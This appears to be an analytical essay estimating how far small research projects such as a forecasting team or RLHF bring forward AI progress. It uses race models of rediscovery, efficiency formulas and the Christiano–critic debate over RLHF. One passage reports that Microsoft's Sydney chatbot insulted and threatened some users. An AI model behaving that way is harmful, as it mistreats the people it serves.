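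1/((n − 1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n − 1)r)

Now suppose that the team has just found the method and nobody else has. Because the rate is constant, the other teams are no closer to success than when they began, so they would need another 1/((n − 1)r) years on average. This is n times as long as the first figure, because a given team has only a 1 in n chance of coming first, and its absence delays nothing if it doesn't.

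With r = 0.5, the two figures are:

| Number of teams | Average delay if one team never starts | Average further wait if that team has just found the method first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 5 | 37 days | 6 months |
| 10 | 8 days | 81 days |

The middle column is for a team deciding whether to start a project, and the right-hand column is for a team that already has an unpublished method and wants to know what publishing it would change. The two are easy to confuse. In a field of ten, a team might correctly estimate before starting that its project will make about a week's difference. If it still uses that estimate once the method works and nobody else has it, it will be wrong by a factor of ten.

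The actual wait varies a lot around these averages. With nine rivals left, there is a 5% chance that they need more than eight months. The short waits also depend on a crowded field. Nine rivals at this rate together succeed 4.5 times a year, which is over 40 times the rate implied by Clancy's 10% a year for an important idea. At Clancy's rate, the average wait would be nine and a half years. Nobody knows r for a typical method in machine learning, but it is probably much higher than in most sciences, because an experiment can take an afternoon and researchers post their papers online within days of finishing.

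The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. Clancy notes that rediscovery may become more likely as a field fills in the knowledge around a missing idea, or less likely as researchers move on to other topics. Rising likelihood seems more common in AI, because each new generation of AI models makes some methods easier to find. The gap would then be shorter than a constant rate implies.

The model assumes that the teams are independent, and if they aren't, its estimate of the delay could be too long or too short. AI researchers read the same papers, build on the same models and move between the same companies. If ten teams are all waiting for a better model to build on, they may all succeed within weeks of its release, and removing any one of them hardly matters. But if they share a mistaken belief about what is worth trying, they are more like one team than ten, and removing the one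 outsider who doesn't share it could delay the discovery by years. The model also removes only one team. If several stay out for the same reason, the delay grows faster than the number of teams removed.

### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses it as an example of a discovery that spread slowly. The post traces it to a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story, and claims it took a few years to become widely known.

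In the summer of 2020, AI Dungeon gave paying players access to a version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Some of them noticed that the model got sums right more often when they had a character in the story explain each step. In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended a similar technique in their paper *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*.

Industrial researchers came to it by a different route. On 30 November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, posted *Show Your Work*, which trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or predicting what a program would do. On 28 January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that very large models could write out intermediate steps without that training if the prompt contained a few worked examples. That May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the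 University of Tokyo and Google replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", which raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

About 18 months therefore passed between the players' discovery and Wei's paper, which made the method famous. That is shorter than "a few years", but it's a long time in machine learning for something that anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tested in an afternoon. Like Gray with the telephone, the players had the idea but did little to develop it. They had no benchmark scores, and few people at the big laboratories were reading forums about a game. If a safety group had tested the trick properly in autumn 2020 and published the results, the method might have come into general use more than a year earlier.

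It is less clear how much earlier publication would have sped up AI. The post claims that the gap "drastically slowed down progress", and a commenter asked for evidence. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. In 2020 GPT-3 was the only well-known model of that size, and it was much worse at following instructions than the version Kojima's team used. But once the method was public, developers began to train models to reason this way, and earlier publication could have made that happen sooner too.

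The papers are less independent of one another than their dates suggest. All three of the later papers had authors at Google, and Maarten Bosma was an author of both the scratchpad paper and Wei's, so Bikard's rule against shared authors would exclude that pair. The players are better evidence of independence, because they found the trick without help from Google. Chain-of-thought prompting also fits Clancy's description of a fragile idea. In 2020 it looked like a way to get a game character to do arithmetic, but it became one of the most important methods of the decade.

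### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

The second case was much faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, but did not publish the recipe. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese companies published their own recipes, DeepSeek with the release of R1 and Moonshot AI in a report on Kimi k1.5.

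The two recipes were very similar. Both relied mainly on letting the model write at length and rewarding it when the final answer was right. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used something more elaborate, such as a second model that graded each step or a search through many lines of reasoning. DeepSeek reported trying both without success, and Moonshot reported good results without either.

DeepSeek's R1 could be a case of independent discovery. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's o1, and R1 used the same algorithm as that work. Other groups had been training models on their own successful reasoning since 2022. Language models had also become good enough to produce a correct chain of thought fairly often, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. On this view, several teams were about to find the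 method when OpenAI found it first.

It could also be imitation. OpenAI kept the details secret but revealed what competitors most needed to know. It said that the method was large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, showed that results kept improving with more training and more time to think, and published several of the model's chains in full. DeepSeek's report credits o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. A team that knows a method works can keep going after failures that would otherwise have stopped it, and can justify using far more computing power.

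Imitation explains the timing better. Without any signal from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have been very unlikely to finish on the same day, four months after o1. But the earlier work explains why they needed only four months, since a company with no experience of reinforcement learning could not have caught up so fast. Most likely, the ingredients were developed independently, but o1 prompted both companies to combine them on a large scale.

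The case therefore supports premise 2 for DeepSeek much better than for OpenAI. Moonshot's report would have described a very similar method on the same day even if DeepSeek had never published its own. But if OpenAI had never released o1, DeepSeek and Moonshot might both have taken much longer, and we can't tell from the 130 days how much longer. The release dates also leave out the time OpenAI had the method before releasing o1. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the company was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, so the discovery came earlier than September.

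Even if there had been no imitation, 130 days would be a single observation. Under the race model, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about five weeks to fourteen years. Relying on premise 2 for a project requires data on many such gaps from similar methods, ideally ones their discoverers kept secret, since secrecy gives a second team the chance to find them independently. Nobody seems to have collected such data for machine learning.

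### When hardly anyone else is looking

Researchers across machine learning were in a position to discover chain-of-thought reasoning. Much of epistemic AI has fewer people working on it, and this affects the estimate of n more than anything else. Short-range forecasting is crowded, though, with more than a hundred bots in a typical Metaculus tournament. Many of them run the same few models and search the same news, so they count for fewer independent teams than their number suggests. Even so, somebody else would probably think of a new way of combining forecasts within months.

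For candour, philosophy or the scoring of very long-range forecasts, there may be only one or two teams trying a particular approach. With two teams, the model gives an expected delay of one year if one never starts, and an expected wait of two years for the other to succeed if one has just done so. With a single team it gives no finite answer, because nobody else is working on the approach and the wait depends on when somebody starts. In that case Merton's second condition, the attention of enough investigators, is not met.

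The number of teams working on a topic can change. If AI companies lost customers because their models flattered people, dozens of researchers might start working on candour within a year, and the expected gap would shrink. Someone who relies on premise 2 for a neglected topic is predicting that more teams will take it up, and should be able to say what would cause that.

The argument that someone else would soon have done the same work is especially likely to be weak for people who choose projects by differential development. They look for work that the market neglects, and the better they are at finding it, the fewer rivals they have.

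## How to estimate the speed-up from a small contribution

A team working on a neglected topic can't easily argue that somebody else would soon have done the same thing, but it can still argue that its share of AI progress is tiny. It can test this claim by counting the effort it puts in, or by starting from a result, such as a method that makes AI slightly better, and estimating how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same improvement. These two approaches can give very different answers for the same team.

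### Counting effort

Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the field's total research effort and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, twice the effort would mean twice the speed. With λ = 0.5, twice the effort makes progress only 41% faster, because some of the extra people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. A team that adds a small share s to the field's effort raises the speed by about λs. If it works for a time D, it brings the threshold date forward by about

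λsD

Ten people are 0.01% of a field of 100,000. If they work for a year and λ is 0.5, they bring the threshold date forward by 0.5 × 0.0001 × 1 year, or about 26 minutes. Even this estimate assumes that their work helps AI in general as much as the average researcher's does.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of λ for AI research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it should be below 1. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first. Some research steps also have to happen in order. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they need several rounds of changes and tests. Trammell argues that a field can use only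 a limited number of researchers at any moment. Near that limit, an extra team would add almost nothing, and λ would be close to zero. He notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit rises.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio λ/θ, using a standard economic model in which the rate of improvement is L^λ × A^(1−θ). Here L is research effort, and θ measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that λ/θ is about 1. But λ and θ could both be 0.5 or both be 1, and the speed-up would be half as large if they were 0.5. The paper suggests an easy way to learn more, which is to ask managers at AI companies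 how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they said that doubling both would produce about 40% more progress, λ would be near 0.5.

The share s depends on who counts as part of the field. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the workforce of each American frontier developer in the single-digit thousands. Only some of these people do research, so all frontier developers together may have about 10,000 researchers. If the field includes everyone who works on machine learning, the number is more like 100,000. The smaller number is better for a team whose work frontier developers would use directly, and it makes the team's share ten times larger.

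Head-counts leave out computing power, and a small non-profit has much less of that than its share of people suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, and another that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, each input matters roughly in proportion to what they spend on it. Adding 1% more people without any extra chips would then increase the field's effort by only about a third of a percent, and the 26-minute estimate would fall to about nine minutes.

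Total spending would cover both people and chips, but it is hard to compare across years because computing gets cheaper while wages don't. Dollars are even more misleading when progress depends on ideas, since a good idea can be cheap to find and costs nothing to reuse. The testing organisation METR studied a contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. If such a trick also made a billion-dollar training run 1% cheaper, it would save $10 million, or 4,000 times what it cost to find. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. But if a safety group might find a trick that works on large models, its modest budget is a poor measure of how much it could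 speed up AI.

The formula λsD also assumes that a lead lasts until the threshold date. It may shrink, because a growing field covers the same ground faster. If effort triples every year and λ is 0.5, researchers next year will work 1.7 times as fast on a problem of the same difficulty, so work that takes 26 minutes today will take 15. After three years the lead would be down to five minutes. This could explain why the commenter expected a one-year advance in 2023 to bring the threshold date forward by only half a year.

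There is a little evidence that leads last longer than this. Another commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* described unpublished work at AI Impacts, a research group, on past advances in AI and other technologies. If technologies followed a trend that depended only on the date, progress should slow after a large advance, but it did not seem to. The commenter warned that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous.

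### A one-off gain

Counting effort gives an average, but a few projects discover something much more useful than their size would suggest. Suppose that AI capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, and that a new method suddenly raises it by a fraction ε. The field is then where it would otherwise have been after a time of

ln(1 + ε)/k

and it reaches every later level that much earlier. The date of the discovery makes no difference.

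If capability doubles every four months, k is about 0.17 a month and a 1% gain is worth about 1.7 days. Four months is a realistic doubling time for one measure of capability, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and found steady growth equivalent to task length doubling every four or five months.

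Most new methods, though, make training more efficient rather than lengthening tasks directly, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary a lot. The next table uses the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The middle column counts only progress in algorithms. The right-hand column also includes growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year, and the calculation uses 4.5. The right-hand column is better for estimating the general speed-up, because more computing power would bring the threshold date closer even if algorithms stopped improving.

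| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Value of a 1% efficiency gain, algorithms only | Value including growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (small models) | 9.0 days | 1.9 days |
| 2.5× a year (frontier-sized models) | 4.0 days | 1.5 days |
| 3× a year | 3.3 days | 1.4 days |
| 3.5× a year (including later stages of training) | 2.9 days | 1.3 days |
| 10× a year (including later stages of training) | 1.6 days | 1.0 days |

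The estimates of annual progress range from 1.5× to 10×, but once growth in computing power is included, a 1% gain equals roughly one to two days of progress in every row.

A 1% gain could also be worth less. In an extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, better algorithms don't help until developers have enough computing power to use them. In that case, a new method might not move the threshold date at all. Even in the ordinary exponential model, a 1% gain brings the date forward by the full amount only if nobody else would have found the method before then.

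### Do early gains compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* claims that early gains compound, which can now be checked. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and later a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replied that exponential growth has no such effect. He first objected to the post's graph, in which a "small increase" in progress brings catastrophe much closer. He estimated that this increase equalled all the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. Another commenter estimated that it was a full doubling of capability.

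The people at Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration. They gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows at 20% a year and becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. Shah asked why they measured the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would have the same value now as later.

His questions show what is wrong with the example. At 20% a year, $2 billion becomes about $12 billion in ten years, but all the other investment in AI grows sixfold too. If the field started with $100 billion, the discovery puts it 2% ahead, which is about 40 days of progress at that growth rate, and the lead is the same ten years later. The real effect in the example is that a fixed sum is a larger share of a smaller field. If the same $2 billion arrived ten years later, it would be only 0.3% of the field, or about six days of progress. But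 this effect doesn't apply to a method that makes training 2% more efficient whenever someone discovers it.

A third commenter agreed with Shah about exponentials, but thought that the post's claim might be true if growth were hyperbolic, with progress speeding up as AI gets better. A simple hyperbolic model is

dC/dt = kC^(1+β)

with β above zero. Capability in this model reaches infinity after a finite time, R. No real system could do that, but the model may still be a reasonable approximation until shortly before its limit. A sudden gain of ε shortens the time to the limit from R to R(1 + ε)^(−β), so every later threshold arrives earlier by

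R(1 − (1 + ε)^(−β))

With β = 1 and R = 36 months, a 1% gain saves about 11 days. If the same gain comes two years later, when R is 12 months, it saves less than four days. Early gains therefore matter more if growth is hyperbolic, as the post suggested.

Shah's method of estimating the effect still works. He estimates it by how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. A field with hyperbolic growth needs longer at the beginning because it is moving more slowly. The estimate therefore already includes compounding, and adding something for it would count the effect twice.

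The 11-day estimate is so much larger than the 1.7-day one because the two examples assume different growth rates today, not because one curve is hyperbolic. Capability is growing at about 17% a month in the exponential example and about 3% in the hyperbolic one. For a small gain ε, both formulas reduce to ε divided by the current growth rate. If the hyperbolic example grew as fast today as the exponential one, its 1% gain would also be worth about 1.7 days.

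So the post was wrong about the exponential curve it used, but it might be right that the same percentage gain is worth more now than in a few years. Estimating what a small gain is worth today mostly requires knowing how fast AI is improving. The shape of the curve matters when comparing a gain today with one in three years, or when the gain is large.

### Which model fits 2026?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. The best fit for these three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. One of the three measures was the logarithm of task length,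 so a straight line on that measure means that task length grew exponentially.

This looks more like one jump to a faster exponential than continuous acceleration. But several accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the data can't rule out hyperbolic growth. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

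Growth would become hyperbolic if AI improved AI research strongly enough. Cunningham and colleagues break this feedback into three steps. More research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If each cycle produces a larger percentage gain than the one before, progress will accelerate even without more people or chips. If each gain is smaller, progress will slow unless developers keep adding people or chips.

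For the first step, they use the ratio of about 1 between growth in efficiency and growth in research effort. They measure the second step on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points; for comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Multiplying the steps together, they calculate that the feedback sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

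The best available estimate is that each one-point improvement in a model raises productivity by about 9%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic had when it launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. This is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2–4% a point over the same 16 points. On these numbers, the feedback was well short of sustaining itself on average over the period.

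The loop may be stronger now than the average suggests, because each new generation of AI seems to help researchers more than the one before. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about the step from capability to algorithmic progress. A shortage of computing power, data, or tasks that AI can check for itself could still weaken the loop.

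Exponential growth is therefore the better working assumption for small contributions in 2026, with a doubling time of about four months if progress is measured by task length. A team that expects feedback to dominate growth soon should treat a gain now as more valuable, and so more harmful, than an equal percentage gain later.

### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier developer will soon have an effective workforce of hundreds of thousands, most of it AI.

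This would shrink a human team's share. If the field's effort grew from the equivalent of 100,000 people to 1 million and the ten-person team stayed as it was, its year of work would bring the threshold date forward by under three minutes instead of 26. The team can use AI too, and if AI makes everyone four times as productive, the team's share doesn't change. But frontier developers can run far more AI researchers than a non-profit can afford, and Forethought expects access to computing power to become a bigger constraint on epistemic tools as AI takes over more of their development.

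Counting AI workers as if they were people probably exaggerates how much the team's share shrinks. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples, because the agents have so far mostly found the low-hanging fruit. An agent that handles 80% of the tasks in a project may account for much less than 80% of its progress if people still do the hardest parts. AI workers also tend to think alike. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. So a small team with an unusual approach could matter more than its share of the workforce suggests.

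The faster AI progresses, the less time a given improvement saves. If capability doubled every two months, a 1% gain would save less than a day.

### A ten-person forecasting team

Suppose ten people spend a year building a forecasting system and publish their methods. Most of their work will be specific to forecasting, such as collecting questions and choosing news sources. They may also discover something that makes AI better in general, for instance a way of training models on past questions that also improves their reasoning. It makes sense to estimate these two parts separately.

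For the ordinary work, the formula is λsD, multiplied by how useful the work is to AI in general compared with the average researcher's. The only figure for this in the debate is a guess about safety research by a commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The commenter thought safety researchers speed up capabilities about 10% as much as they would by working on them directly, but said others seemed to put it closer to 100%.

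The speed-up from the possible discovery depends mainly on when somebody else would have found it. Suppose that it makes frontier models 1% more efficient to train. If nobody else would have found it before the threshold date, the speed-up is about 1.4 days, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. But if another team would have found it six months later, the field would have caught up by then, and the only remaining speed-up would come from the extra research that better AI did in those six months. Using the fourfold productivity figure, 1% more efficiency raises research effort by about 0.6%. Putting that into λsD, with λ = 0.5 and D = 6 months, gives about half a day.

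The inputs below are mostly guesses, chosen to cover a wide range:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field, in people or their equivalent | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Usefulness of the ordinary work to AI in general | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| λ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Speed-up from the ordinary work** | 1 second | 3 minutes | 7 hours |
| Chance of a discovery that improves frontier models | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
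| Gain in training efficiency if it happens | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Time until someone else would have found it | 1 month | 6 months | after the threshold date |
| **Average speed-up from a possible discovery** | under 1 second | 15 minutes | 2.7 days |
| **Total** | about 1 second | about 17 minutes | about 3 days |

The low and high cases are very unlikely, because every input would have to be extreme in the same direction. The central figure of 17 minutes is the average of a 98% chance that the team brings the threshold date forward by about three minutes and a 2% chance that it brings it forward by about half a day. None of the cases includes shrinking leads, which would lower the estimates, or the reactions of investors and rival developers to the team's success, which could make them much higher.

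The estimate depends most on the chance of a general discovery and the size of that discovery. Raising either one alone from its central value to its high value increases the total from 17 minutes to about two and a half hours. Doing the same with any other input gives at most 43 minutes. The number of AI researchers in the world, which people often cite when they say their share is tiny, affects the estimate less than the team's chance of finding something that frontier developers would want to use.

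The likely speed-up depends on the project. A team that looks for better ways to average forecasts from existing models has almost no chance of making those models cheaper to train. A team that develops a new way to train models to reason about uncertain evidence has a much better chance, even if both teams have ten people and the same budget.

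## The dispute over RLHF and other safety research

Safety researchers have already produced one training method that frontier developers wanted to use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern version in 2017 as a way to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following January.

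People in AI safety have long argued about whether RLHF brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano's defence relies partly on the argument that the capabilities were coming anyway. He and his main critic both estimated the speed-up in weeks, and hardly anyone else has made such an estimate for a real project.

### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. His first project trained simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of what they did. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, then led a team that applied the method to language models. Christiano wanted RLHF to work so that researchers could move on to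 harder problems, such as supervising an AI on tasks that people can't judge well unaided.

He argues that RLHF made little difference to AI companies' income when he wrote, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, works nearly as well. He says RLHF was becoming more important, but it was also "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. He also expects any safety project to have a small effect on capabilities by default, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, they aren't trying to speed it up, and adding more people brings diminishing returns. He accepts that the details of a particular project could change this conclusion.

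Christiano also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning capability that people aren't using yet. People would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He would rather have the first AI that transforms society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending has more room to jump from a lower level. He expects most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so he thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

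The overhang argument is hard to combine with the claim that others would have built RLHF anyway. If another team had been about to build it, OpenAI's restraint would have left very little capability unused. The two arguments work better as alternatives. Either the threshold date hardly moves, or it moves and the world gets some of the lost time back later. A commenter doubted the second option because more advanced AI would also help reckless people. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also rejects the overhang argument as a reason to advance capabilities on purpose. Christiano wasn't trying to advance them, but his motive doesn't change the effect on the threshold date.

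### The critics' case

Oliver, the main critic in the comments under Christiano's post, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

He also denied that RLHF was bound to happen anyway. He said that GPT-3 had been available for a year and a half before ChatGPT (it was nearly two and a half years), and that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group at OpenAI.

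He overlooked DeepMind. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, along with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, as an application of RLHF, and DeepMind published Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow is poor evidence that someone else would have found the method, because DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving had since moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he was a senior author of the Sparrow paper.

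University research provides better evidence. Brad Knox and Peter Stone trained a program on human feedback in 2008. In September 2019, Florian Böhm and colleagues published a system that learned from human ratings which summaries were good, then used reinforcement learning to write better ones. OpenAI's team published its first results with language models the same month. So the idea was probably coming anyway. It is less certain that anyone would have applied it to a model as large as GPT-3, because no university could afford to train one.

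Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. The podcast page for *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Oliver objected that Schulman had safety motives too, and might not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed a barrier to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The claim that someone else would have done the work is harder to defend if that person belongs to the same community and would respond to the same arguments, because a general decision by safety researchers to hold back might have stopped both of them.

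Oliver also remembered people working on RLHF giving a different defence before ChatGPT. He said they had claimed that their work might well not happen without them, and that it would not help to sell AI, because if it did, more capabilities researchers would have been working on it. He admitted that he might be misremembering, and Christiano said he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later.

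If Oliver's memory is right, this is a serious problem for the reply. Defenders of a method can say that it must be commercially unimportant when nobody else is working on it, and that it is coming anyway when many people are. RLHF moved from the first situation to the second while Christiano and his colleagues were developing it, and neither argument would have given them a reason to stop at any point.

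### Did RLHF have a substitute?

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. He believed it succeeded mostly because it was a conversational assistant, ordinary people could easily use it, and most of them hadn't realised how good language models had become.

Two other OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough test, since OpenAI used RLHF for text-davinci-003 but not for text-davinci-002. A commenter who used these models most days had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another had run small, informal Turing tests with 002 and found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. But 002 had also learned from human feedback, because OpenAI had trained it to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. Comparing it with 003 therefore gives some evidence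 about the value of reinforcement learning, but very little about the value of human ratings.

Oliver found his best evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Oliver concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a commercially unviable product. Others thought Microsoft had simply done a bad job. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both had also been trained without RLHF. Sydney is weak evidence either way, because it is a single product and the claim about its training was a guess. One commenter suggested a plausible reason why RLHF could matter more than its effect on average quality implies. It may improve good answers only modestly but prevent more of the terrible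 ones, which matter a lot to a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot.

Later research partly supports Christiano. In May 2023 a team led by Meta researchers published LIMA, a paper about a model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers, without RLHF. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time. But LIMA reports that the model was less robust than commercial products, the weakness Oliver would have predicted. The team also chose its examples after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant looked like.

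The same month, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between answers without using reinforcement learning. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 in 2023 and the simpler method for Llama 3 in 2024. Anthropic had already replaced some of the human ratings with AI ratings. Developers found substitutes for reinforcement learning and for some of the human ratings, but most kept training models on judgements about which answers are better. Christiano was right that OpenAI's exact method was replaceable, but the evidence is weaker for his claim that imitation would have been almost as good.

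Neither side counted what RLHF might have contributed to reasoning models. DeepSeek didn't need human ratings to teach R1 to reason, but RLHF had given developers software, staff and years of practice in using reinforcement learning on language models. This may have sped up the arrival of reasoning models a little, though nobody has estimated by how much.

### How many weeks?

At first, Christiano thought $10 billion was an unreasonable estimate for ChatGPT. He said that if Oliver credited every important event in AI this generously, their effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. To explain his figure, Oliver estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, thought it could vary by about 50% from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion was therefore 8–20% of the $50–125 billion he attributed to products.

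Christiano hadn't realised that Oliver was defining investment so broadly, and said he could probably agree that ChatGPT had increased it by 2–5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about how such effects add up. A hundred independent events that each shift investment by $10 billion would produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, because many of the shifts cancel out.

The two of them then made these estimates:

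| What changes | Who estimated it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| 2–5% more investment in a single year | Christiano | Under 1 week |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT instead of withholding it | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The investment and competition that followed ChatGPT | Oliver | 8–16 weeks |

The single-year estimate of under a week limits how high λ, the discount for diminishing returns, can be. In the formula λsD, a 5% increase for 52 weeks gives a speed-up of 2.6λ weeks, which is under a week only if λ is below about 0.38. A 2% increase gives 1.04λ weeks, so λ could be as high as 0.96. If Christiano meant the estimate to cover the whole range, he was assuming stronger diminishing returns than the 0.5 used above for a ten-person team, which would give 1.3 weeks at the top of the range. His assumption isn't unreasonable, since much of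 the money went on things other than research.

His estimate for a lasting increase seems low by comparison. At a λ of 0.38, 5% more investment speeds up progress by about a week for every year it continues, so a speed-up of one or two weeks accounts for only a year or two of extra investment. If the threshold date were ten years away, a permanent increase would bring it forward by more than that, unless most of the lead disappeared along the way.

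Oliver thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He based this on what he called a random guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. His multiplier turns Christiano's 1–2 weeks into 3–10 weeks, and he raised this to 8–16 weeks to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense. Although their views looked opposite at first, the midpoints of their estimates for ChatGPT differ by about a factor of five.

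Another commenter thought Oliver's investment figures were inflated and guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. If four big technology companies had each spent that much in 2023, each could have paid for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when their total staff numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The lower total doesn't help Christiano's case. If AI investment was only $50 billion, the extra $10 billion was a 20% increase, and with λ at 0.38 a single year of it speeds AI up by nearly four weeks.

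These estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF was only part of its success. ChatGPT could also have succeeded without waiting for RLHF. Christiano expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4, at the latest, how good language models had become, and OpenAI released that model 15 weeks after ChatGPT.

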